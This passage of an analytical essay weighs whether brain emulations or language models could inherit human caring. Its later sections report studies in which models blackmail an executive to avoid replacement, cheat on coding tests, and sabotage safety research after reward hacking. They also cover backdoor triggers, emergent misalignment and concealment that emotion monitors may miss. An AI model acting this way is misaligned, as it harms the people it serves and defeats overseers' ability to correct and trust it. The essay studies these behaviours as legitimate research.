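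If engineers switch learning on, they have to get the learning rules right. djbinder expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to change as people do under chronic exposure to a drug. It would still be recognisable, but its learning, emotional control and personality would be altered. It might also drift into states that no living brain can reach, in which case experience with drugs would be no guide.

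This comparison is sensible, but the evidence for it is somewhat indirect. The memo's examples include antidepressants, sedatives, lack of sleep and a variant of one enzyme, all of which can affect how neurons fire as well as how they learn. In the citalopram trial, people's choices changed after a single dose, which was probably too soon for much rewiring. So these examples are good evidence that chemistry matters, but not that learning rules are especially easy to disrupt.

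The effects of chronic drug exposure also range from harmless to disastrous, and nobody knows which of them a given mistake in the learning rules would resemble.

To work out the learning rules, researchers would need many measurements of how a known type of neuron, in a known state, changes after a known input. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but does not know how many are needed. The hypothalamus would probably need a disproportionate share. However, most differences between people may lie in their wiring rather than their learning rules. If so, researchers need to work out the rules only once, and can test them on animals before anyone scans a human.

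The emulation would also need a body, or something that sends the same signals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of body chemistry would involve roughly 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change slowly enough to need little computation. Learning how the donor's drives respond to each compound would be much harder. The emulation would also need things to do and people to talk to, since people deprived of sensation or movement seem to suffer mental deficits within days. Engineers could probably ignore the growth of new neurons in an emulation that runs for a few days, but not in one that runs for a year.

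### Whether such a copy would be more trustworthy than other AI

The memo expresses doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system, even if the copying went well, because developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have spent far more effort designing, aligning and testing it. It shares Bostrom's doubt about how even a perfect copy would behave in such strange circumstances, and argues that emulations would arrive after very capable AI and cost far more to run. These are reasons not to rely on emulations for safety, but they have no bearing on whether a particular emulation cares.

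The best reply is that people have known the donor for decades, in situations that nobody designed as tests, and what they learned about her should apply to the copy. Good behaviour that developers have trained into a model is weaker evidence, because of the mimicry problem. The model's advantage in visibility might also shrink once a brain runs as software, because engineers can then read every simulated voltage and compare the effects of a simulated injury or drug with what happens in people.

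This reply is fairly convincing for a frozen emulation that spends an hour on a problem the donor would have recognised. It is weak for an emulation that has been learning for a year under rules nobody has checked, because the donor built up her good record under different rules. The memo's conclusion that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy seems right about the second kind, which is the kind that would be useful for most work.

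### What experts expect

Two surveys published in 2025 asked experts whether preserved brains could support emulation. For the larger one, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues in 2024 emailed researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, from 12.1% of the first group and 7.3% of the second. The invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to answer.

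For one question, respondents imagined having a detailed structural map of an animal's brain and recordings of activity from other animals of the same species. They gave the probability that someone could in theory create an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median answer was 40%, rising to 62% when the recordings came from the same animal. This suggests that a donor's brain activity should be recorded before the scan.

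The survey also shows that the level of detail needed is unsettled. About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of changes in connections and their strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. But a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. When asked how likely it is that anybody could ever decode some memories from a well-preserved brain, respondents gave a median answer of 41%, but their answers tended to cluster around 10% and 75%.

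The smaller survey is *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025). Biostasis is the preservation of people in the hope that future technology can revive them. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied, most of whom do research in the field. On average, they gave a 62% probability that emulation "will ever be technically able to revive any people" preserved by 2025. Sixteen of the 22 at least leaned towards regarding their own emulation as genuine revival. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

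Neither paper reports a question about motivation, attachment or concern for others. The closest question, in the biostasis survey, is which measurements would show that a brain had kept the information critical for "personal identity and most long-term memories". Seventeen respondents chose traceable wiring, and four said that no measurement of this kind would convince them. Respondents might count love for a sister as part of personal identity, but they were not asked to.

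Neither survey therefore gives an estimate of f, the chance that a copy is faithful where it matters for caring. The earlier calculation used 0.6 for f, and its resemblance to 62% is a coincidence. An emulation could keep its donor's memories and lose her concern, as happens in frontotemporal dementia. However, a copy cannot be more likely to keep both the donor's memories and her concern than to keep her memories, so a neuroscientist who gives 40% for the memories should give at most 40% for both.

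Nobody knows how much lower the second figure should be. A more useful survey would ask people who study the hypothalamus and social behaviour about something specific, such as whether an emulated vole would still prefer its partner after a month.

### A standard that someone could check

Engineers may have to build an emulation before neuroscientists agree on the right level of detail. In that case, they could use the donor's own variability as the standard. On tasks that involve her drives, the copy's responses should differ from hers by no more than hers differ from day to day, including under conditions that the engineers did not use to fit the model.

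To make this possible, the donor would repeat a set of tasks on many days before the scan. The tasks might measure how hard she will work to help her sister, how soon she telephones after a silence, and how much money she gives up to spare a stranger an electric shock. She would do them when rested, hungry, short of sleep and upset. For each task and each condition c, the standard is

|E(c) − D(c)| ≤ s(c)

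where D(c) is the donor's average response, s(c) is its standard deviation from day to day, and E(c) is the emulation's average response.

Suppose the donor, when rested, gives up 50p on average for each shock she spares a stranger, with a standard deviation of 8p. An emulation that gives up 45p passes. After a sleepless night, her average falls to 42p, with the same standard deviation, but the emulation's falls to 20p, so it fails. If the engineers had fitted the model only to data from rested days, this failure would be their first sign that they had copied her usual level of concern but not what keeps it up when she is tired.

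The roadmap's noise standard is similar, but it concerns errors in the model's internal values. Small errors there could add up, and measuring responses catches their combined effect. Engineers should also check whether the remaining differences are all in the same direction. An emulation that cares slightly less than the donor in each of ten conditions could pass the test in every one, but ten independent random errors would all fall on that side only about once in 1,000 times.

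The testing required depends on the claim. One day of testing could support the claim that the emulation reacts with concern now. To show that it has kept the donor's attachments, the engineers must compare its reactions to the sister, a friend and a stranger. To show that it still cares after months, they would have to let it live for months and test it again, allowing for as much variation as the donor showed over a similar period.

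It would be wise to choose a donor with steady moods, because erratic moods would make s(c) large and the standard too easy to meet. Averages can also hide rare lapses. If an emulation gets through n sessions without a serious lapse, the engineers can be 95% confident only that lapses occur in fewer than about 3/n of such sessions. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 sessions. If each session lasted an hour, that would cost about $120 million at the memo's estimate of roughly $40,000 an hour. The donor would need more than eight years of daily sessions to provide a baseline of the same size, so for rare lapses the engineers would have to rely on what her family and colleagues remember.

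## Could a language model inherit caring from human text?

A language model has no donor whose family could describe her, but it does come from people through their writing. If human text carries enough of whatever makes people care about one another, a model trained on it might care too, and its origin would be a reason to think it does.

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations. It can then continue almost any document, in the voice of a good person or a dishonest one. In post-training, they give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the parameters further, so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. Some of this training is meant to give the Assistant a particular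 character. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the company trains its assistant, Claude, to respond warmly and to have good character. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes the methods for training character as largely unexplored in the open literature. Developers also reward models for succeeding at tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematical problems.

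### Text written by people who care

Human text might provide the kind of causal connection that Sober's reasoning about shared descent requires. If people had never cared about one another, there would be no condolence letters and few forum answers from strangers with nothing to gain. A model trained on the remaining text would differ from the models we have.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) gives a reason to think the connection is unusually direct. Someone who sees a neighbour take up skateboarding will imitate him only if she wants to, which depends partly on whether she admires him. A pre-trained model doesn't need to want to imitate, because training turns each observation directly into behaviour. If the next letter in the text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in that situation. Byrnes thinks that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" because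 they underlie the behaviour. He estimates that imitation accounted for about 99% of the competent behaviour of language models in 2025.

If he is right, imitation can extend to conduct that no developer has observed. Kindness in internet text is rarely part of a plan to deceive. People who are kind on one page mostly stay kind on the next, and diaries and memoirs describe what some of them did when nobody was watching. A model that imitates the whole pattern should usually stay kind too. This partly answers the mimicry argument.

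Later training can undo the advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a pre-trained model's behaviour is kind and would stay kind, 1% is kind only until there is something to gain from betrayal, and the rest is grumpy or incoherent. Training on people's approval removes the grumpy and incoherent behaviour. The two sorts of kindness look the same, so their ratio stays at 30 to 1, and the treacherous share rises to about 3%. Byrnes expects that training which then rewards the model for completing tasks by any means will favour treachery. If it makes treacherous behaviour five times as common relative to lasting kindness, the treacherous share rises to about 14%.

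A more basic problem is that text is an effect of caring, and copying an effect need not copy its cause. A plaster cast of a footprint depends in detail on the foot that made the print, but it has none of the foot's bones or muscles. Similarly, a model's parameters could depend on human concern in many ways without containing anything that functions like the drive circuits. Sober could assume that ancestors tend to pass on their traits, but someone would have to establish that writers tend to pass on theirs to a model through text.

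Cruelty also shapes what people write. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that a model trained on all of human behaviour, good and bad, can produce disagreeable characters. Even if a model does inherit motives from text, it is not obvious whose motives it will have.

### A working model of caring

A better argument is that predicting text well can force a model to reproduce the process that caused the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue it correctly, a model needs some way of multiplying, and a model that has one is really multiplying. The paper also describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A Claude model that had only been through pre-training continued the story by having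 David write a lukewarm reference, which required it to represent what each of them wanted and knew.

Suppose the woman in the earlier examples writes a letter after hearing that her sister is ill. A model may predict the letter best by having a part that registers the sister's trouble, weighs it against the woman's other concerns, and changes what she does next. If that part did this in full, it would be functional caring, even though training produced it only to predict text.

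In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues hold that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. The Assistant's behavior might therefore depend on the same model of caring that was used in pre-training to predict what a worried sister would say.

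They expect this kind of reuse because it is the simplest way to fit the training. Nearly all post-training consists of dialogues, and a helpful, well-informed person could plausibly speak the Assistant's lines. Adapting a character the model can already simulate should be easier than developing a new agent from scratch. They compare this reuse to the way evolution adapted the bones of the vertebrate forelimb into arms, wings and flippers.

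The forelimb comparison resembles Sober's argument from ancestry, except that the ancestor is a character in the pre-trained model. It supports the claim that the Assistant inherits its motives from such characters, but it doesn't show whether those characters have motives anything like those of the people they are modelled on.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in a December 2025 talk that natural selection could not make animals want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model does have human-like concepts, including goodness, and he says training could turn them into motives. But training may also leave them unused. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, though he denies that these must be catastrophic.

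### The actress and the drunks

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that learning to predict people gives a language model human motives. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. Learning this does not make her drunk. If it did, she would think sloppily, she might confuse one drunk with another, and her predictions would get worse. Anyone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would learn to keep her sober.

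Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a person can predict an angry friend by letting part of herself become angry, because she and her friend have the same kind of brain. A language model starts with nothing like a human brain, so it can't take this shortcut and will probably find another method. They extend the point to kindness, writing that a model that expressed noble sentiments might move them to tears, but "It wouldn't be real."

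This is a good reply to the claim that predicting kind people makes the whole predictor kind, but the persona account is a weaker claim. It requires only that part of the model works as caring does while the model simulates a caring character, and that post-training keeps that part in use. Drunkenness is also a convenient example for this reply, because it impairs prediction. A part that gave weight to the sister's welfare whenever the character was her sibling would not impair prediction, and might well improve it.

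An actress also has a life outside the theatre, and she had wants of her own before she took the part. Anyone who thinks a model has similar wants has to explain where they came from. Task training is one possible source. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, networks have learned to play Go better than any human after starting with random parameters and seeing no human games, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a human character to build on.

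The comparison still shows that a model can depict a motive without having it. *Large language models as actors* (2025) quotes Colin Fraser on a game of tic-tac-toe against Claude. Claude behaved strangely for a player trying to win, yet in the accompanying dialogue it appeared to have considered every angle. In Fraser's view, the model was writing a story about a competent player, and was doing that well.

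A novelist who can't play chess can write a convincing grandmaster, as long as the novel never gives the moves. Similarly, to predict a text, a language model has to reproduce more of what caused it when more of that cause shows in the text. A model could predict a condolence card while reproducing very little of the caring behind it. It would have to reproduce much more to predict a son's diary of the ten years he spent nursing his father, with his lapses and recoveries, and such diaries are rarer than cards.

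Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the language model and the machinery that runs it, from the characters it produces. In their account, no actor stands behind the characters. They describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down" and think it inappropriate to ascribe beliefs or goals to it. But they concede that once a character can send emails, the difference between pretending to act for itself and really doing so starts to look "a little moot". That is right for a single email, because if it summons a doctor, the doctor comes whether or not the character was pretending. But someone who relies on the system also needs to know that it won't drop the role.

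Marks and colleagues describe several views of what might make a language model play the Assistant. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. People often draw such a model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the characters, and only the characters have goals. In an intermediate view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that selects which character to run.

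Their example is a model that developers train to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a character who lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the topic comes up. In the second case, no character lies, but the system still deceives its users. A similar switch could defeat an argument about caring. The system might talk to the lonely widow through a character who cares about her, then change to the salesman when she mentions burglars. Examining the kind character, however closely, would not reveal the switch.

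Marks and colleagues are unsure which of these views is correct. In the earlier formula, f was the chance that a copy was faithful where it mattered for caring. Here it becomes

f = r × s

where r is the chance that pre-training built a working model of caring, and s is the chance that, if it did, the finished assistant reliably acts through it. With invented values of 0.6 and 0.7, f is 0.42. If the character the developers chose is certainly a caring one, and an unfaithful copy again has a 0.2 chance of caring anyway, the assistant has about a 0.54 chance of caring.

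### Similar problems, similar mechanisms

Training might lead a language model to something like caring even if the human text carried none. This could happen if caring is a good solution to the problem of living among people and being useful to them, and training sets the model that problem. Similarly, birds and bats evolved wings separately because both needed to fly.

Some evidence suggests that brains and artificial networks arrive at similar solutions. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* argues that they learn similar functions and representations. It reasons that because the human genome has only 3 billion base pairs, while an adult brain has 100 trillion synapses, the brain must learn most of its abilities, as an artificial network does. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* reports on research that revisited earlier findings of strong correlations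 between language models and the brain's language network.

This evidence has little bearing on caring because it concerns the language network, which is in the cortex and is shaped by learning. The circuits that make a mouse look after pups are largely in the hypothalamus, where genes determine much more of the wiring. Three billion base pairs are far too few to specify every synapse, but they may be plenty to specify some small groups of specialised cells. If brains and models come to resemble each other by learning from similar data, that is no reason to expect them to share drives that animals mostly do not learn.

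Evolution and training also pose different problems. Parental care presumably spread because parents who cared left more surviving offspring, whereas developers reward a model for writing replies people like and completing tasks. Byrnes thinks that this kind of reward, without imitation, leads by default to callousness. He imagines an observer without social drives who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but does not come to want anything for Ahmed's sake. If cooperating benefits an agent in 95% of situations, the agent can learn to cooperate in those but not in the other 5%.

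Convergence might still produce caring in a language model, but nobody could presume it because, as with slave-making in social insects, no common origin would support the inference. Researchers would have to find the mechanism in the model and show that it works like caring. The mechanism would then be their evidence, and they would not need an argument from origin.

### Drives that engineers build in

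Engineers could also write a social drive into a system rather than rely on training to produce one. Byrnes has worked on this for years, mainly for a type of AI that nobody has built. It would learn the way he thinks the cortex does, from a reward function that programmers write to do the job of the brain's steering subsystem.

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) proposes starting from two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the same reaction when the friend's feelings are about oneself, and he thinks it develops into pride and a wish to follow social norms. He would leave out the reversed versions that humans have for enemies, which make them enjoy an enemy's pain and want to pick fights.

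Byrnes describes several ways this could go wrong. Sympathy Reward alone might lead a powerful system to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward could restrain it, but only if the two were balanced, and nobody knows the right balance. The system would also need to recognise whose feelings count. Too narrow a criterion would leave it indifferent to people, while too broad a one might lead it to spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A system that seeks one person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the person reacts to how it seems. Byrnes expects even his favourite plan to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

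As an argument from origin, this is only as good as the neuroscience behind it. A scan can copy a circuit that no one understands, but engineers who write a drive are copying a theory of it, and Byrnes calls his own theory a sketch. People could also infer less about the new system than about an emulation from their long experience of human sympathy, because that sympathy develops in a human body and culture, among people of roughly equal power, and alongside the drives that Byrnes would remove.

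*Brain-inspired LLM alignment* adapts the idea to language models. The model would generate several possible thoughts, each about a sentence long, and extra outputs on the network would score each one for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. A formula written by people would combine the scores, and the model would keep the best thought if its total was positive. This design resembles a brain's, but the network would learn to score thoughts from labels generated by other AI systems. Any human concern in those labels would have come from text, so the design does not avoid the difficulties of learning from text.

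Byrnes suggests that a language model trained to reproduce human output is presumably imitating the whole system that produced it, including the drives. This is his explanation for why language models do not generally write like a person whose brain's steering has been replaced by a constant signal. A model might write that way if it were like a cortex without steering, to which engineers need only add the missing part. Byrnes and some of his readers have discussed online what such a person would be like. For a constant signal meaning "keep going", he first suggested someone who talked with no inhibitions at all, and later something like a manic episode. A constant bad signal would be more like depression.

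A language model that writes considerate text may be imitating the effects of people's drives, so the text is poor evidence that the model has drives of its own. For the same reason, engineers who added a drive to a model could not credit the drive with the model's good behaviour until they had switched it off and seen what changed.

### Distilled emulations

Some hypothetical systems lie between an emulation and a language model. Suppose engineers have a faithful emulation of the woman who loves her sister, but it is too expensive to run. They could train a cheaper network to reproduce what the emulation does, a process called distillation.

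They might train the new network on the emulation's neural activity, so that it has to match the simulated hypothalamus as well as the words and movements. This preserves much of the argument from origin, but the network could match the activity without copying the mechanism that produces it. A car's speedometer tracks the speed of the wheels accurately without affecting them. The network might likewise reproduce the activity of the attachment circuits and separately work out what to say to the sister, with no connection between the two.

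The engineers could silence the emulation's oxytocin neurons, change its dopamine levels, or keep it awake for two nights, and train the new network to match the results. If the network also matched the results of interventions they had left out of the training, they would have good reason to think that its parts influence one another as the emulation's do. The inference from the donor's caring to the network's would then be nearly as strong as the inference to the emulation's.

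Alternatively, engineers might train the network on behaviour alone. Suppose the emulation telephones the donor's sister after about ten days of silence. One network could learn this by developing something that builds up during a silence and eases when the sisters talk, while another could learn it by counting ten days. The two would behave alike in any ordinary month. But if the telephone broke, the first might grow restless and write a letter, while the second would dial again ten days later. The donor's love for her sister is a reason to expect both networks to call, but it does not show which one the engineers have made.

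A brain emulation's developers could at least keep testing it in unusual situations, such as when a telephone is broken, and add the results to its training. A language model's developers have no such source of data. They train the model on what people chose to write down, which comes from millions of authors with different loyalties and is mixed with fiction and computer code, and then shape it to suit its users.

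The inference from copied drives to caring weakens most when engineers stop training the system on brain activity and train it only on human behaviour. Such training doesn't directly require the system's internal workings to match a person's. They may still match, if reproducing the causes of behaviour is the best way to predict it, but someone has to show that they do.

To show that a language model inherited caring from human text, researchers would need to trace a causal route from the mechanisms by which people care, through the text they wrote, to a mechanism in the model that shapes what the assistant does. They would need to find a part of the model that responds to how someone is faring and changes what the assistant does for that person. They would then have to disrupt that part and check whether the assistant helps less while keeping its knowledge and fluency. To test whether the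 part came from human caring, they could train a second model on text from which they had removed as much human concern as possible, and check whether the same part still formed. Removing that concern cleanly would be hard because so much of what people write expresses it.

If all of this succeeded, an argument of the same form as the one for emulation would apply to a language model. It would save researchers less work than it does for emulation, because they would have had to find the mechanism first. But the mechanism's origin would still be evidence about how the model would behave in situations they had not tested. A mechanism that formed by tracking how caring people behave in many situations, such as illnesses, quarrels and shipwrecks, is more likely to make the model act as a caring person would in a new emergency than one that formed by pleasing users.

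## What experiments and deployed models show

Nobody has yet traced caring from human writers to a mechanism inside a language model. The closest work concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 corresponding to words such as "desperate", "calm" and "loving". They then altered those states to see how the model's behavior changed.

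### Finding emotion concepts and changing them

When a language model processes a word, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion, and forbade it to name the emotion. They averaged the activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

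v = a(emotion) − a(all)

The researchers call the result, v, an emotion vector. It is a direction in the space of possible activations. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great because Tylenol has taken away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when it was 1,000. The user sounds equally cheerful in both cases, so the vector must reflect the danger.

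To strengthen or weaken an emotion concept, the team added a multiple of its vector to the activations while the model was running:

h′ = h + α·n·v

Here h is the original list of activations, n is their usual size, v has length one, and α is the strength of the push. A negative α weakens the concept. Researchers call this method steering.

In one experiment, the model managed a fictional company's email. It learned that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Small pushes in either direction (α = ±0.05) greatly changed how often the model blackmailed him.

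| Change to the model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

These figures come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished model recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

In another experiment, the model had to write programs for seven tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time when the team weakened "desperate" (α = −0.1) and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it (α = 0.1). In one example where strengthening "desperate" led the model to cheat, its written reasoning showed no obvious desperation, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause.

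### What steering adds

Both salesmen who visited the widow noticed that she was lonely. A scanner might have found activity in both men's brains that rose whenever she mentioned her son, but it would not have shown which man was going to call the son.

A language model has to keep track of grief, debt and the weather to predict text about them, so we can predict little about what the model will do from a vector that is active during sad passages. If researchers change the vector and the model's behavior changes, they have shown that the vector can influence behavior. Wu and colleagues used the same logic in their experiments with light in the brains of male mice.

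A strong push might have effects that the vector never has in ordinary use. Weakening "desperate" reduced blackmail from 22% to zero, which suggests that the vector also contributes at its usual level. But subtracting "desperate" may also push the model towards something like calm, so it isn't quite the same as removing a part.

The results were less encouraging for "loving", the vector whose name sounds most like caring. It became more active just before Claude's reply in every scenario in one set, including one where the user complained that Claude's last answer was useless. The team then strengthened and weakened the vector in a conversation with a user who believes that their paintings predict the future and is now afraid to paint disasters. Claude normally disagrees politely and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety. Strengthening "loving" led Claude to tell the user to paint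 with intention "instead of fearing your gift", while weakening it led Claude to reject the delusion more bluntly.

A friend who cared would want to relieve the fear without reinforcing the delusion. This vector seems to control affectionate manners more than concern for how the person's life goes, so researchers can't find concern by looking for a vector with the right name. Claude may still have such concern, since the push was twice as strong as in the blackmail table, and people who love someone can also act unwisely.

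The overdose case would be a better test. Researchers could weaken whatever in Claude responds to the danger, then check whether Claude stops warning the user but can still state the safe dose when asked. If so, the weakened part would be much closer to a mechanism of caring.

### Why this is not a standing concern for anyone

The donor's concern for her sister lasts between telephone calls. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, a language model's emotion vectors instead track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the Assistant and characters in stories.

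The team tried to find a longer-lasting state by training a classifier to detect what a character felt even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. In dialogues written for the purpose, it identified the right emotion 39% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

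Sofroniew and colleagues caution that a model may not need a lasting state, because it can look back at earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant again. This is fair, since the donor doesn't worry about her sister while asleep either. Her brain still keeps a disposition to worry, which a late-night call can set off. A model's parameters might similarly hold a disposition to be concerned about people in general. But unless its developers give it some form of memory, it cannot stay attached to a particular person after the conversation ends, and nothing builds up in it while that person is away.

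Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behavior. They do not claim that the model feels anything or that its mechanisms resemble the brain's. They also expect many other factors to contribute to blackmail and cheating.

The study supports one part of the case for inheritance from text. The emotion vectors were active in similar patterns before and after post-training, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. This suggests the Assistant reuses machinery the model developed to predict human writing. The model's stated preferences among 64 activities were also similar before and after, except that post-training lowered its preference for harmful activities. So at least some of its reluctance to do harm came from its developers rather than directly from the text.

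### Emotions or situations

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions interpret a situation and reorganise how a creature deals with it. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they feel a stronger urge to escape. Goldenberg and Gross think that Claude's vectors partly interpret the situation but only adjust the output, as any other feature of the context would, rather than reorganising how Claude deals with it.

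This is a sensible standard for caring too, since caring directs attention. But the emotion study mainly measured what the model wrote, so it is weak evidence that nothing else changed. Researchers could check whether strengthening "afraid" makes the model rely more on the threatening parts of a prompt, or whether strengthening something like concern makes it pick up details that matter to the user.

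*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a different explanation of the steering results. The model may represent situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and the vectors may pick up these representations because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering with the "desperate" vector would then work by making the model act as though it had run out of options.

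Peiris draws on Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In tests reported there, strengthening negative emotions made the model less likely to take destructive actions, whereas desperation tended to rise before it cheated. Strengthening "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, also made destructive actions less likely, perhaps because both suggest a situation that calls for care.

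Some of the evidence is weaker. The vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented a wrong proof, which Peiris considers odd if they are emotions, but students also often feel very satisfied when they hand in wrong proofs.

The most useful part of the argument is a proposal to check the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had studied these episodes with a different tool and had not reported the vectors for them. If the vectors stayed flat while the other tool detected concealment, someone monitoring the model's emotions would miss some of its most dangerous conduct. The corresponding worry about caring is that the "loving" vector marks conversations in which people usually write warmly. It might then disappear in an emergency that calls for help but not for warm words.

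### Narrow training and broad changes

A little further training can change how a model behaves, whatever it got from human text. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. Such answers made up about 20% of its replies to eight selected questions and about 6% of its replies to a larger set chosen in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

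The effect depended on what the flawed code implied about the assistant. Training on the same code did not make the model malicious when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another version, the assistant in the examples wrote insecure code only if the prompt contained a certain trigger. The resulting model's answers looked normal until the trigger appeared, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

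Other teams found the same effect with different training. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models trained on bad medical advice, including very small ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identifies a pattern of activations associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a model malicious, and training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good conduct reversed the damage. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became willing to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread to other misconduct.

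A programmer who spends a year writing shoddy code for a dishonest boss may become cynical and careless, but he is still very unlikely to start recommending the enslavement of humanity. He can do the work with reservations and go home to people who know him. A model trained on bad code has no such protection, because training directly adjusts whatever makes that code more likely.

The patients with prefrontal damage are also a poor match, because they still gave normal answers about clear wrongs, while the model's answers went wrong. And no one could restore a patient's concern with a few hundred examples of kindness.

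Training seems to have moved GPT-4o towards the sort of character who would hide a flaw from a customer, as the persona selection model would predict. A reader's idea of a character can change in a similar way. If a builder in a novel plasters over a crack and sells the house, the reader expects him to lie about other things as well. The reader would not expect this if the builder had made the crack to train surveyors.

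If that is right, the training made the Assistant less likely to be a caring character but left the model able to simulate one. In the earlier formula, r (the chance that pre-training built a working model of caring) would stay the same, while s (the chance that the assistant reliably acts through it) would fall. Human text contains both caring and uncaring characters, so we can't tell from the model's origin in that text which kind the user will meet.

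An emulation with accurate learning rules should resist this sort of change about as well as its donor would. It would lose that resistance if its owners adjusted its connections directly, as developers do with a language model.

### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how often AI agents exploit a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

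All of these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Learning from human text therefore doesn't determine how often a model cheats when it has the chance.

The comparison can't show what determines a model's tendency to cheat, because the models also differ in size, in the exact text they learned from and in their later training. Later training is the leading candidate. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that training often teaches models to cheat, because a model that is rewarded whenever it passes a check may find ways to pass without doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suspects training methods. CyberScoop reports that in AISI's tests, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, which is some evidence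 against size as the explanation.

Human text may still have given every model some honesty, and training for high scores may then have reduced it more in some models than in others. The cheating rates would look much the same whether or not this happened.

Cheating is also only indirect evidence of not caring. Most of these tests have no obvious victim, and a person who cheats on expenses may still care deeply about other people. A low cheating rate may result from training against this kind of cheating. In that case the mimicry argument applies, and the rate is weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

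Even at the best rate, lapses could be frequent. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%.

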